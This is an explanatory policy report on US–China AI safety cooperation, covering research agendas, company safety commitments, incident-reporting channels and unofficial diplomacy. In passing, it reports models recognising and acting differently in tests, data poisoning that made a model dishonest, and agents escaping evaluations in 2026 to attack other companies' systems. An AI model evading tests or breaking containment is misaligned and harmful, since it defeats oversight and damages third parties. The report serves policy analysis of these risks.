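**Tests that a model cannot recognise.** Some models can tell that they are being tested and behave differently. The 2026 edition describes an evaluation by Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results could not reliably show whether the model was aligned. Researchers could give a model the same task twice, once with an obviously invented company and once with details copied from real work. If the model cheats only in the second version, the first was a bad test. Researchers could then look for the details that gave the test away and remove them.

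The scientists at the IDAIS meeting in London wanted developers of open-weight models to filter their training data, and the Consensus explains what researchers still need to learn about this method. In an experiment it cites, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards before training a model. When they then tried to teach the model the missing material, it resisted more than ten times as well as models given standard safety treatment after training. Methods for making a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have done worse, failing after several hundred steps of retraining. Researchers do not yet know which other kinds of knowledge they can filter out, or how to filter accurately across many languages.

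**Testing without revealing secrets.** An outside tester needs access to a model, but the developer may fear that the tester will steal it. The tester fears that a developer who sees the questions will train the model to pass. Both editions propose a "double-blind" arrangement in which the tester cannot see the model's parameters and the developer cannot see the test. Researchers know that secure systems like this are possible, but they still have to build efficient ones and decide how much access each test requires. An American and a Chinese laboratory would have even more reason to want such a system than two companies in the same country.

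### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Bengio chairs the resulting report, whose second edition came out in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It describes evidence for policymakers and recommends no policies. For example, it reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, whereas the Consensus calls for researchers to design tests that models cannot recognise.

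More than 30 people wrote the report and had the final say over its content. Specialists reviewed early drafts, and a later draft went to companies, civil society groups, senior scientific advisers and an expert panel. According to a summary on Bengio's website, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one panel member. The panel gives technical advice but cannot veto findings, so it is harder for a government to weaken the text, and nominating a member does not mean endorsing the conclusions.

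China took part in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, but the United States did not back it. In July 2025 the list of panel members still included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, alongside China's nominee, Zeng Yi. By February 2026 the published list of nominating countries included China but not the United States. Bengio said the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether the US government objected to the content or was avoiding international commitments in general.

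Individual Americans remained heavily involved as writers and senior advisers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the report. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers, and a researcher from Concordia AI belonged to the writing group, but no Chinese AI company appears among the reviewers. The report therefore had the Chinese government's support but not the US government's, and its support from companies was American. A separate United Nations panel began work the same month, and IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two experts from each country among the panel's 40 members.

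Policymakers should treat the report and the Consensus as the work of one group of experts, not as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chairs the report and helps steer the Consensus, and Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang advise on both. The Consensus also takes much of its evidence from the report.

### Which research rivals can share

The Consensus argues that competitors have reasons to share some safety research, as Boeing and Airbus do, because an accident hurts the whole industry. But research that makes a model safer can also make it more useful, and a joint project can reveal secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of research for four dangers:

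| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival gain ground | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable if it checks only what both sides already know | Possible, for example about chips or data centres | A hidden flaw could let a party fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Little direct risk, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
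| Infrastructure | Possible, since tools have many uses | Less likely to go unnoticed on a shared system | Depends on what it connects to | Possible through hidden flaws or misuse of computing power |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible if partners share ways to get the best performance from a model | Likely for cyberattacks, less so for bias | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests |

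Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas. In verification, one party makes a claim and the other checks it. An inspector might confirm that a company trained a model on a particular dataset, which reveals much less than an open-ended search for what the data were. Similarly, under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed foreign aircraft to photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution they had agreed on in advance.

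Protocols are written procedures, such as a common format for reporting AI accidents. They are fairly safe to share because they mostly record what everyone already knows, though this also limits what each side can learn from them. The United States has occasionally gone further and given a rival useful technology. In the early 1960s it explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons.

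Evaluations are harder to share because, as IAPS also warned, they can teach a rival how to get more out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. The instruction is useful in tests, but developers also built it into products. The Consensus warns that methods of drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive. Yet it lists some risk evaluations among the promising areas for cooperation, citing Bucknall and colleagues, who rated evaluations as one of the two harder areas. The two positions are compatible if partners test for problems such as false or biased answers and leave out weapons, but then they would not be working together on the most dangerous abilities.

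Researchers at Western institutions made these ratings, and Chinese experts might rank the dangers differently. For instance, Beijing might see a joint project on verifying chips as riskier if it feared that Washington would use the results to enforce export controls. Bucknall and colleagues also did not compare the benefits of each area, so a government cannot tell from their table whether the benefits of a risky project would outweigh the risks.

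### Joint research since the agreement

American and Chinese researchers have written AI safety papers together for years. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American authors in the field and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data. Even so, most American papers on AI safety had no foreign author.

Cooperation has declined across technology as a whole. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, before the field began to split along strategic lines. Kan and Meghjani report in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows* that an Australian think tank examined more than 7 million papers in 74 fields and found that Americans take part in about a quarter of China's international collaborations,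 down from more than half ten years earlier.

The most recent figures for AI are steadier. Knight, a reporter at *Wired*, analysed the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found 141 collaborations between American and Chinese laboratories among 5,290 papers in 2025. That was up from 134 among 4,497 the year before, though the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. The papers cover all of AI, so these collaborations could include work that makes models more powerful as well as work on safety. The figures also cannot show whether the Singapore Consensus had any effect, because the deadline for submitting papers was in May 2025, only weeks after the first meeting.

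There is no public evidence that either edition has led to a joint US–China research project. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue a shared goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The American and British AI institutes collaborated in 2024 by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model. The Consensus offers the United States and China something closer to coordination. Their governments had little opportunity to collaborate, since by September 2026 they had gone over two years without an official AI dialogue, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Private groups have made small starts. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the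 Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

Funding is another obstacle. The Consensus calls for more public and private investment but sets no target, whereas the first IDAIS statement demanded a third of research spending. None of the Consensus's contributors promised any money. An American foundation that wanted to fund such work in China would still face Chinese restrictions on foreign non-profits.

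## Contacts and safety commitments between Western and Chinese AI companies

AI companies can delay the release of a model, whereas the Singapore Consensus can only recommend research. Contact between American and Chinese developers could therefore reduce risk more directly than contact between professors, but little is publicly known about such contact. Companies in both countries have made similar safety promises, largely without negotiating with each other, and have kept them unevenly.

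### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings. The Financial Times revealed them in January 2024, and Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) summarises its report.

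The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, so the Western companies met nobody who could change how ByteDance or Baidu built a model. Il Sole 24 Ore's headline, *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, is therefore misleading. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend.

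The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion, investment in safety research and the need for international standards. A negotiator who was present said anonymously that the White House and British and Chinese officials supported the talks. Il Sole 24 Ore reports only that the governments knew about them.

According to Firstpost, the talks contributed to the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and to the British summit that November. The first claim is hard to assess because the Security Council met in the same month as the first Geneva meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment. The organisers planned further discussions on how to align AI systems with laws and social norms, but the newspaper accounts do not cover what followed.

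### Company signatures on public statements

Besides the Chinese executives who signed the Beijing red lines, a few other people with company ties have signed the scientists' statements. Concordia AI reported that those who signed in Shanghai in 2025 included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who advises xAI.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), went further in October 2025 by signing an appeal to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories, but none of those companies' leaders. The institute organised the appeal and counts signatures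 in its grades, so it is not a neutral judge of the signatures' value.

A chief executive's signature should mean more than an employee's, because a chief executive can change the company's plans. But in June 2026 Zhipu was planning to use money from a share listing to pursue artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). Zhang has not clearly contradicted the appeal, because general intelligence is not the same as superintelligence, but achieving general intelligence could bring superintelligence much closer.

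### What the companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. In February 2025, just before the next summit in Paris, MLex (2025) reported that an updated British list also included MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the number of Chinese companies to three.

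In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), the original signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In it, each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it had chosen them and give examples. It would assess its models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If its safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or release the model. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

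China's AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with the state institute CAICT, launched its own AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud business and all three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments. The Chinese commitments therefore included many more of the country's leading developers than the Seoul commitments did, though Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was not on the list.

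The Chinese signatories promised to appoint a head of safety, protect their data and equipment, tell users about a model's limits and study the risks of AI agents. They also promised to have red teams test models before each release or update. For large models, they would prioritize reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law, whereas the Seoul commitments focus on severe risks.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that Chinese and Western companies' commitments were converging. They do converge on safety teams and red-teaming. But the Chinese companies promised to set "realistic safety risk baselines" without promising to publish them or to withhold a model that exceeded them.

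In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) issued a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. It adds a promise to take part in international exchanges and share experience of managing risks. It also calls for companies to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations. But it no longer refers specifically to AI agents, which a year later caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

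Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed scheme that same month, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Companies do not sign it, but any developer can use it as a guide. It divides models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the model has crossed an early-warning line, so the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control the release.
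- **Red:** the model has crossed an intolerable threshold, so the developer should suspend development or release.

The current version of AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is 1.5, according to the project's website. Its tests cover seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and fraud by groups of AI systems.

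| | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | Shanghai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company publishes its own | Each company sets its own "baselines" and need not publish them | Common yellow and red lines |
| Testing before release | Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Red-team before each release or update | Use test results to decide how to release a model, and test again later |
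| Outside checks | Consider outside tests where appropriate; explain what part outsiders play | General openness to public oversight, but no outside testing | The laboratory tests other developers' models, but cannot compel them to act on the results |
| If the risk remains too high | Do not develop or release the model | No promise to stop | Suspend development or release |

The Shanghai framework comes closest to what the IDAIS scientists asked for in Venice, with common warning thresholds and a defined response to each, but it is the only one of the three that no company has promised to follow.

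### Evidence of compliance

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published one, none of them Chinese. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) also found, in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, that none of the Chinese companies had fulfilled their Seoul commitments.

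Zhipu still had not published a framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence. Mistral, a French signatory, had not published one either, so the failure is not limited to Chinese companies. Zhipu was more open than its Chinese rivals Alibaba and DeepSeek in that it answered the institute's questionnaire and they did not.

American companies have published frameworks but changed some of the most important promises in them. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to follow if others didn't. The Seoul text lets companies revise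 their approach if they explain why, so this is not necessarily a breach, but a promise to pause provides much less assurance if it lapses when a competitor continues.

Compliance with the Chinese commitments is harder to judge because the companies promised little that is specific. CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and tests by March 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. In July it published summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what individual companies were doing. Five more companies had joined by then, but they were phone makers and network or security firms, not leading model developers.

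Elmgren and colleagues reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the revised commitments. But a reader replied below the article that the second round was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek had already disclosed how it carried out the original commitments. Outside testing would be more informative than either list of signatories. In 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, though a company with a weak model could choose not to register.

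Independent groups can test a model without an invitation if they can get access to it. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 Chinese and foreign models in 2025 and placed all of them in the green or yellow zones. It ran some of its tests with software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so testing methods had spread between countries without any agreement between companies. In later work for version 1.5, the researchers found that contaminating only 1 to 5 per cent of a model's data could make it dishonest on other subjects.

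Concordia AI runs a separate monitoring platform that covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It calculates risk indices for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the indices rose sharply over the platform's first year of data. The scores of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low, while those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell.

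The trend later worsened. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. An August update, listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This suggests that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. It does not prove that any company broke a promise, because a more capable model can be more dangerous even with the same safeguards.

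Some Chinese developers have recently become more careful. By October 2026, Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and ByteDance had set up a new safety department, though it is too early to tell how much power that department has. In Shanghai that July, Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treated safety as legal compliance rather than as a research priority of their own.

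### What keeps the companies apart

American trade restrictions discourage even conversations they allow. In January 2025, weeks before the Paris summit, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American goods and technology to listed organisations. When the department added the Beijing Academy of AI two months later, Elmgren and colleagues noted that non-commercial contact remained legal, but that the line between legal and restricted contact was unclear for a technical subject like AI. A cautious lawyer at an American company might tell staff not to discuss testing with Zhipu at all.

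Several people told Graylin and colleagues that the restrictions also make Chinese models less safe, because developers have less computing power left for tests. This is plausible, since large evaluations need a lot of computing power. But Chinese developers also want the restrictions lifted for commercial reasons, and they decide how much of their computing power goes to safety.

Accusations of copying have made American companies wary of giving Chinese developers any access to their models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. A safety test can look much like distillation, since both involve sending a model thousands of questions and saving the answers. The companies would need to agree in advance on who could run a test and what the testers could do with the results.

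Competition law is another concern, even for companies in the same country. Under American antitrust law, rivals that agree to delay their products may be illegally restraining trade, whatever their motive. Telling a competitor about a security flaw carries less legal risk than agreeing on a release date.

A coordinated pause would therefore be especially difficult to arrange. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms others could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that neither company said what would start or end a pause, or who would decide. The two companies would have to settle those terms with Chinese competitors they rarely meet, or ask governments to do it.

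Commercial rivalry gives Western and Chinese AI companies less reason to seek contact. Cheaper Chinese models threaten the prices that American companies can charge, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. In June 2026, DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of all its departments. Developers also have few chances to meet at diplomatic events. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to that month's G7 summit. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* names no Chinese company among the guests.

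### Sharing information about incidents

No known arrangement for sharing information about incidents connects American and Chinese developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to tell one another about security flaws, attacks on their models and dangerous new capabilities. The forum said in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what they had shared.

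The only reporting duties that the Future of Life Institute lists for Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek are legal duties to report to the Chinese authorities. These mainly concern unlawful content, such as forbidden text or harmful fake videos, so they might not cover a model's escape from a test. The Seoul commitments would not connect the two countries' developers either, even if companies fully complied, because companies promised to share sensitive details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. Zhipu could report to Beijing and OpenAI to Washington without either company learning what had happened to the other. The channel that the White House announced in September 2026 links governments, which would have to pass any warning on to developers.

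Developers might have used a direct channel to share details of the incidents of July and August 2026. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all reached the live internet during evaluations that should have contained them, and three of the four attacked other companies' systems, according to Last Week in AI (2026). OpenAI's incident came first. The three American companies could have exchanged details through the Frontier Model Forum, but Moonshot had to rely on what others published.

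Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI later gave a detailed account at a security conference. Any developer, including Moonshot, could learn from these public reports. But a company must be careful about publishing a flaw that others have not yet fixed, because attackers can read the report too. A private warning could reach other developers sooner and include the details they need to check their own test systems.

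## How unofficial talks reach governments, and what they changed in AI policy

Experts in an unofficial dialogue can change government policy only if officials learn of their ideas and use them, a process called transfer. Ron Fisher, a conflict resolution specialist, defines transfer to include both effects on people, such as a change of attitude, and products, such as a framework for negotiations. Later scholars added movement in other directions, such as from one dialogue to another or to the public. In *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, Paffenholz and Hashem (2022) recommend that anyone tracing transfer establish what is moving, who should receive it and how it gets there.

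Participants in the AI dialogues might pass on a sentence for a communiqué or a lesson from a scenario exercise by briefing the Pentagon, writing a report for a Chinese ministry or publishing a statement. One of them might also join a government. Researchers distinguish influence on the process of official talks, as when a glossary helps American and Chinese officials understand each other's terms, from influence on the outcome, as when a dialogue leads officials to accept a rule they would otherwise have rejected. Influence on the outcome is harder to achieve and much harder to prove.

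### What studies of transfer can show

Most of the research concerns wars and peace negotiations. Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. The organisers worked mainly through influential people and affected the negotiating process more than its outcome. Çuhadar found one case of successful transfer to an outcome, in which the organisers had carried out their plan well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. Transfer suffered when more people or ideas from a dialogue reached one side's negotiators than the other's.

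Because all four initiatives dealt with the same conflict, comparing them helps identify conditions that help unofficial talks succeed, but four cases cannot show how often such talks do. The finding about unequal transfer is relevant to AI because many Americans in the AI dialogues lost their audience when the administration changed in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts kept theirs.

*Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012) covered more initiatives in less depth. It listed 79 Israeli–Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004 and drew on interviews with 19 organisers and two workshops. The organisers had unvalidated theories about when ideas reach officials, and they did little planning for how to pass ideas on.

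Their count also shows why it is hard to link unofficial talks to results. In the years after the Oslo Accords, 28 projects aimed to produce ideas for an agreement. After the second Palestinian uprising began in 2000 and official talks collapsed, only 9 did. The second period was shorter, which explains part of the drop, but the number of projects that aimed at better relations held steady at 14. If organisers are busiest when governments already want to negotiate, agreements will tend to follow unofficial talks even when the talks did nothing to cause them.

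In 2010 the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt statistically compared many attempts at mediation, so that one famous success such as Oslo could not decide the result. Official mediators did better than unofficial ones working alone, and the two together did better still. But mediators do not choose conflicts at random. If governments welcome private help mainly in conflicts that are close to a settlement, combined efforts will look more effective than they are. The AI dialogues also differ from the mediation Böhmelt studied, because they take place in peacetime and seldom aim at a settlement.

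Paffenholz and Hashem gathered the views of 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants who had taken part in, organised or funded unofficial talks on the wars in Yemen and Syria. Most attempts to pass ideas from these talks to officials had failed, chiefly because the official peace talks had stalled. One interviewee described a group of Syrian experts who met twice and sent anonymous recommendations to the UN envoy, who passed them to the government and the opposition. The interviewee guessed that the government had "binned" them but never found out. Another said that the best conversations with officials took place in coffee breaks, which leave no record.

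A different approach is to follow one dialogue over time. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* proposes a "Reflective Practice Model", in which organisers take a series of snapshots and look for changes between them. The model is a response to the difficulty that every dialogue is different and that donors, organisers and scholars want to measure different things. Before each round of an AI dialogue, organisers could ask participants what they think the other government would accept, and see whether the answers become more accurate. They would learn whether the participants understood each other better, but not whether the talks had improved any minister's understanding.

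All these methods face the same obstacles. Participants keep talks secret, sometimes for their own safety, and several of Paffenholz and Hashem's interviewees refused to let their comments about their programmes be quoted or summarised. Most of the evidence comes from people who organised or attended the talks and would like them to have mattered. Nobody can observe what the governments would have done without the talks.

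One can still test a claim of influence by asking whether the idea appeared first in unofficial talks, whether participants briefed officials, whether officials confirm that they used the idea, and whether governments would probably have done the same anyway. The third question is the least useful for AI, because the US and Chinese announcements on the subject do not credit any unofficial dialogue. Edelman, who values Track II partly because it gives governments deniability, compares it to a UN group of experts on cybersecurity, whose ideas governments could take up or abandon. Officials who want that freedom have no reason to name their sources, so the lack of credit is weak evidence that the dialogues had no influence.

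### The talks of 2023 and 2024

On 15 November 2023, at a summit near San Francisco, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. A participant in the unofficial dialogues has claimed that AI would not have reached the leaders' agenda without Track II.

There is some support for this. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for four years, and staff of Western AI companies had held private talks with Chinese experts that year. Henry Kissinger, then 100 and a private citizen, met Xi in Beijing that July. In October, he and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison called in *Foreign Affairs* for the two presidents to discuss the dangers of AI.

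But the presidents had other reasons to raise the subject. ChatGPT had made AI a public issue a year earlier. In the month before their summit, China published a Global AI Governance Initiative, Biden signed an executive order on AI, and both governments sent officials to the British summit at Bletchley Park. The presidents would probably have discussed AI without any unofficial talks, though the talks may have persuaded some officials that the other government would take part seriously.

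The American and Chinese governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement and announced no project. The US government called the discussions "candid and constructive", and the Chinese government described them in similarly polite terms. The US delegation complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on chips.

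Hass blames the poor result on a lack of diplomatic preparation. Geopolitechs' description of the delegations fits this explanation. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and brought specialists in AI safety and technology. The foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team, rather than the officials who usually negotiate on AI. The Americans had come to discuss the risks of AI, while the Chinese treated the meeting more as a way to steady relations between the two countries.

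Hass was not in government in 2024, however, and he helps run a dialogue that offers the kind of groundwork he thinks was missing. Better preparation would not have settled the dispute over chips. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had announced their points of agreement a month before the Geneva meeting, so officials had a list of subjects on which well-connected experts from both countries agreed. Either they did not use it to plan the meeting, or it did not help much.

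The governments later agreed to hold a second round, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, the two countries' leaders had never formally confirmed this before. The case that unofficial talks on AI influenced the official record is strongest for this statement, because the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had published much the same principle that April.

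The principle of human control over nuclear use was official American policy well before the unofficial teams published it. In October 2022 the Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who would later lead the American team in the Brookings dialogue, was in charge of policy at the Pentagon when the review appeared. Britain and France made a similar promise that year, and in early May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The dialogue may have added evidence that Chinese experts with ties to their government could accept the principle too.

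The wording gives some support to the idea that officials drew on the experts' work. The American promise of 2022 covered both the information that reaches a president and the decision itself, so it could rule out relying on AI alone to warn of an attack. The unofficial statement of April 2024 mentioned only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and the sentence from Lima is similarly narrow. Officials may have borrowed the narrower version from the experts, but they could also have arrived at it themselves, since negotiators often cut a proposal down to the part that both governments can accept.

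Participants probably told officials about the principle, since both teams had close ties to their governments. But there is no public record of such a briefing or of how Chinese leaders decided to agree. A memo in which a Chinese official recommended the wording and mentioned the dialogue would be strong evidence of its influence. Historians of Pugwash have seldom found such direct evidence, even with access to Soviet archives.

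Biden and Xi would probably have agreed on something similar without the dialogue, though perhaps not in 2024. Washington had been asking for the commitment, and Biden, with two months left in office, had reason to want a result. China gave up little by agreeing, since it did not have to change any weapons or admit inspectors, and no leader wants a computer to decide on nuclear war in their place. On the other hand, China had halted official nuclear arms control talks that July, which made the remaining private conversations more valuable. The dialogue may have made agreement easier, but the evidence does not show that it caused the agreement.

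### The talks of 2026

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that they had agreed to launch a government dialogue. Officials announced only an agreement to talk, not the signed pact that some websites reported. The White House had not formally announced even that agreement, and Trump told Fox News that it was hard to set up guardrails "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, and spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors. He also described a sudden jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model, which he expected OpenAI and Google to match soon.

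Bessent had said meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to arrange. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks and would spend a month deciding which ministries should send officials. The two delegations discussed AI in September, during trade consultations in the United States. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

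Who leads the official talks affects how easily ideas from the unofficial dialogues reach government. Diplomats and security officials led the official talks in 2024, but the Treasury led the American side in 2026. Several of the best-connected Americans in the unofficial dialogues had worked at the Pentagon or on China policy in the White House, and their former colleagues were no longer preparing the meeting.

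Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Afterwards both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House published the American text as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The passages on AI are nearly identical, so officials must have agreed on the wording. The Americans used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text put it "in November". The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

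Three days after the visit, Guo told reporters that China would continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China had taken the same position around the time of the 2024 Geneva meeting, and the United States had not endorsed it then.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the governments to use the next round to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the round was still due. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen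 after an alert.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government's account of that meeting mentions a separate session of the dialogue, and no results from such a session are public. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, and Trump asked for cooperation on "super intelligence" along with farm products and energy.

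Bessent announced a different result the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope is unclear because he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to "major military actions". The first phrase could cover a missile defence system that fires within seconds, while the second might cover little more than the start of a war. The Chinese account does not mention the agreement, though Xi did say that AI must always remain under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in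 mid-December.

### How much of this came from unofficial talks

The table applies three of the four tests to each step. It leaves out official confirmation, which is missing throughout.

| Official step | Did the idea appear earlier in unofficial talks? | Did participants brief officials? | Would it probably have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023: agreement to hold talks | Yes, experts had been meeting since 2019 | Officials reportedly knew of and supported the company talks in Geneva | Very likely |
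| May 2024: Geneva meeting | It followed from the leaders' agreement | Americans in the Thailand series briefed the Pentagon, but on military AI | Very likely |
| November 2024: nuclear statement | Experts published it in April 2024, but it was US policy by 2022 | Probably, though there is no public record | Probably, perhaps later |
| May 2026: agreement to open a dialogue | Yes, Chinese and American experts had called for talks | No public record | Probably, because of the new models |
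| September 2026: incident channel | Yes, though governments already had hotlines for other dangers | No public record | Probably, after that summer's incidents |
| November 2026: humans in military decisions | Partly, in the Brookings–Tsinghua statement of April 2024 | No public record | Hard to judge without a text |

The incident channel has the most detailed forerunners. The Venice statement proposed incident reporting in 2024, and Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong both asked for a way to communicate about accidents in May 2026. Officials also had their own models, including the 1963 nuclear hotline and the 2015 US–China cybercrime hotline. In July and August 2026, AI agents from companies in both countries escaped from tests. After that, officials hardly needed academics to tell them that they might have to call each other. They may still need help with details they have not published, such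 as which incidents to report, and the unofficial groups have already worked on relevant definitions and exercises.

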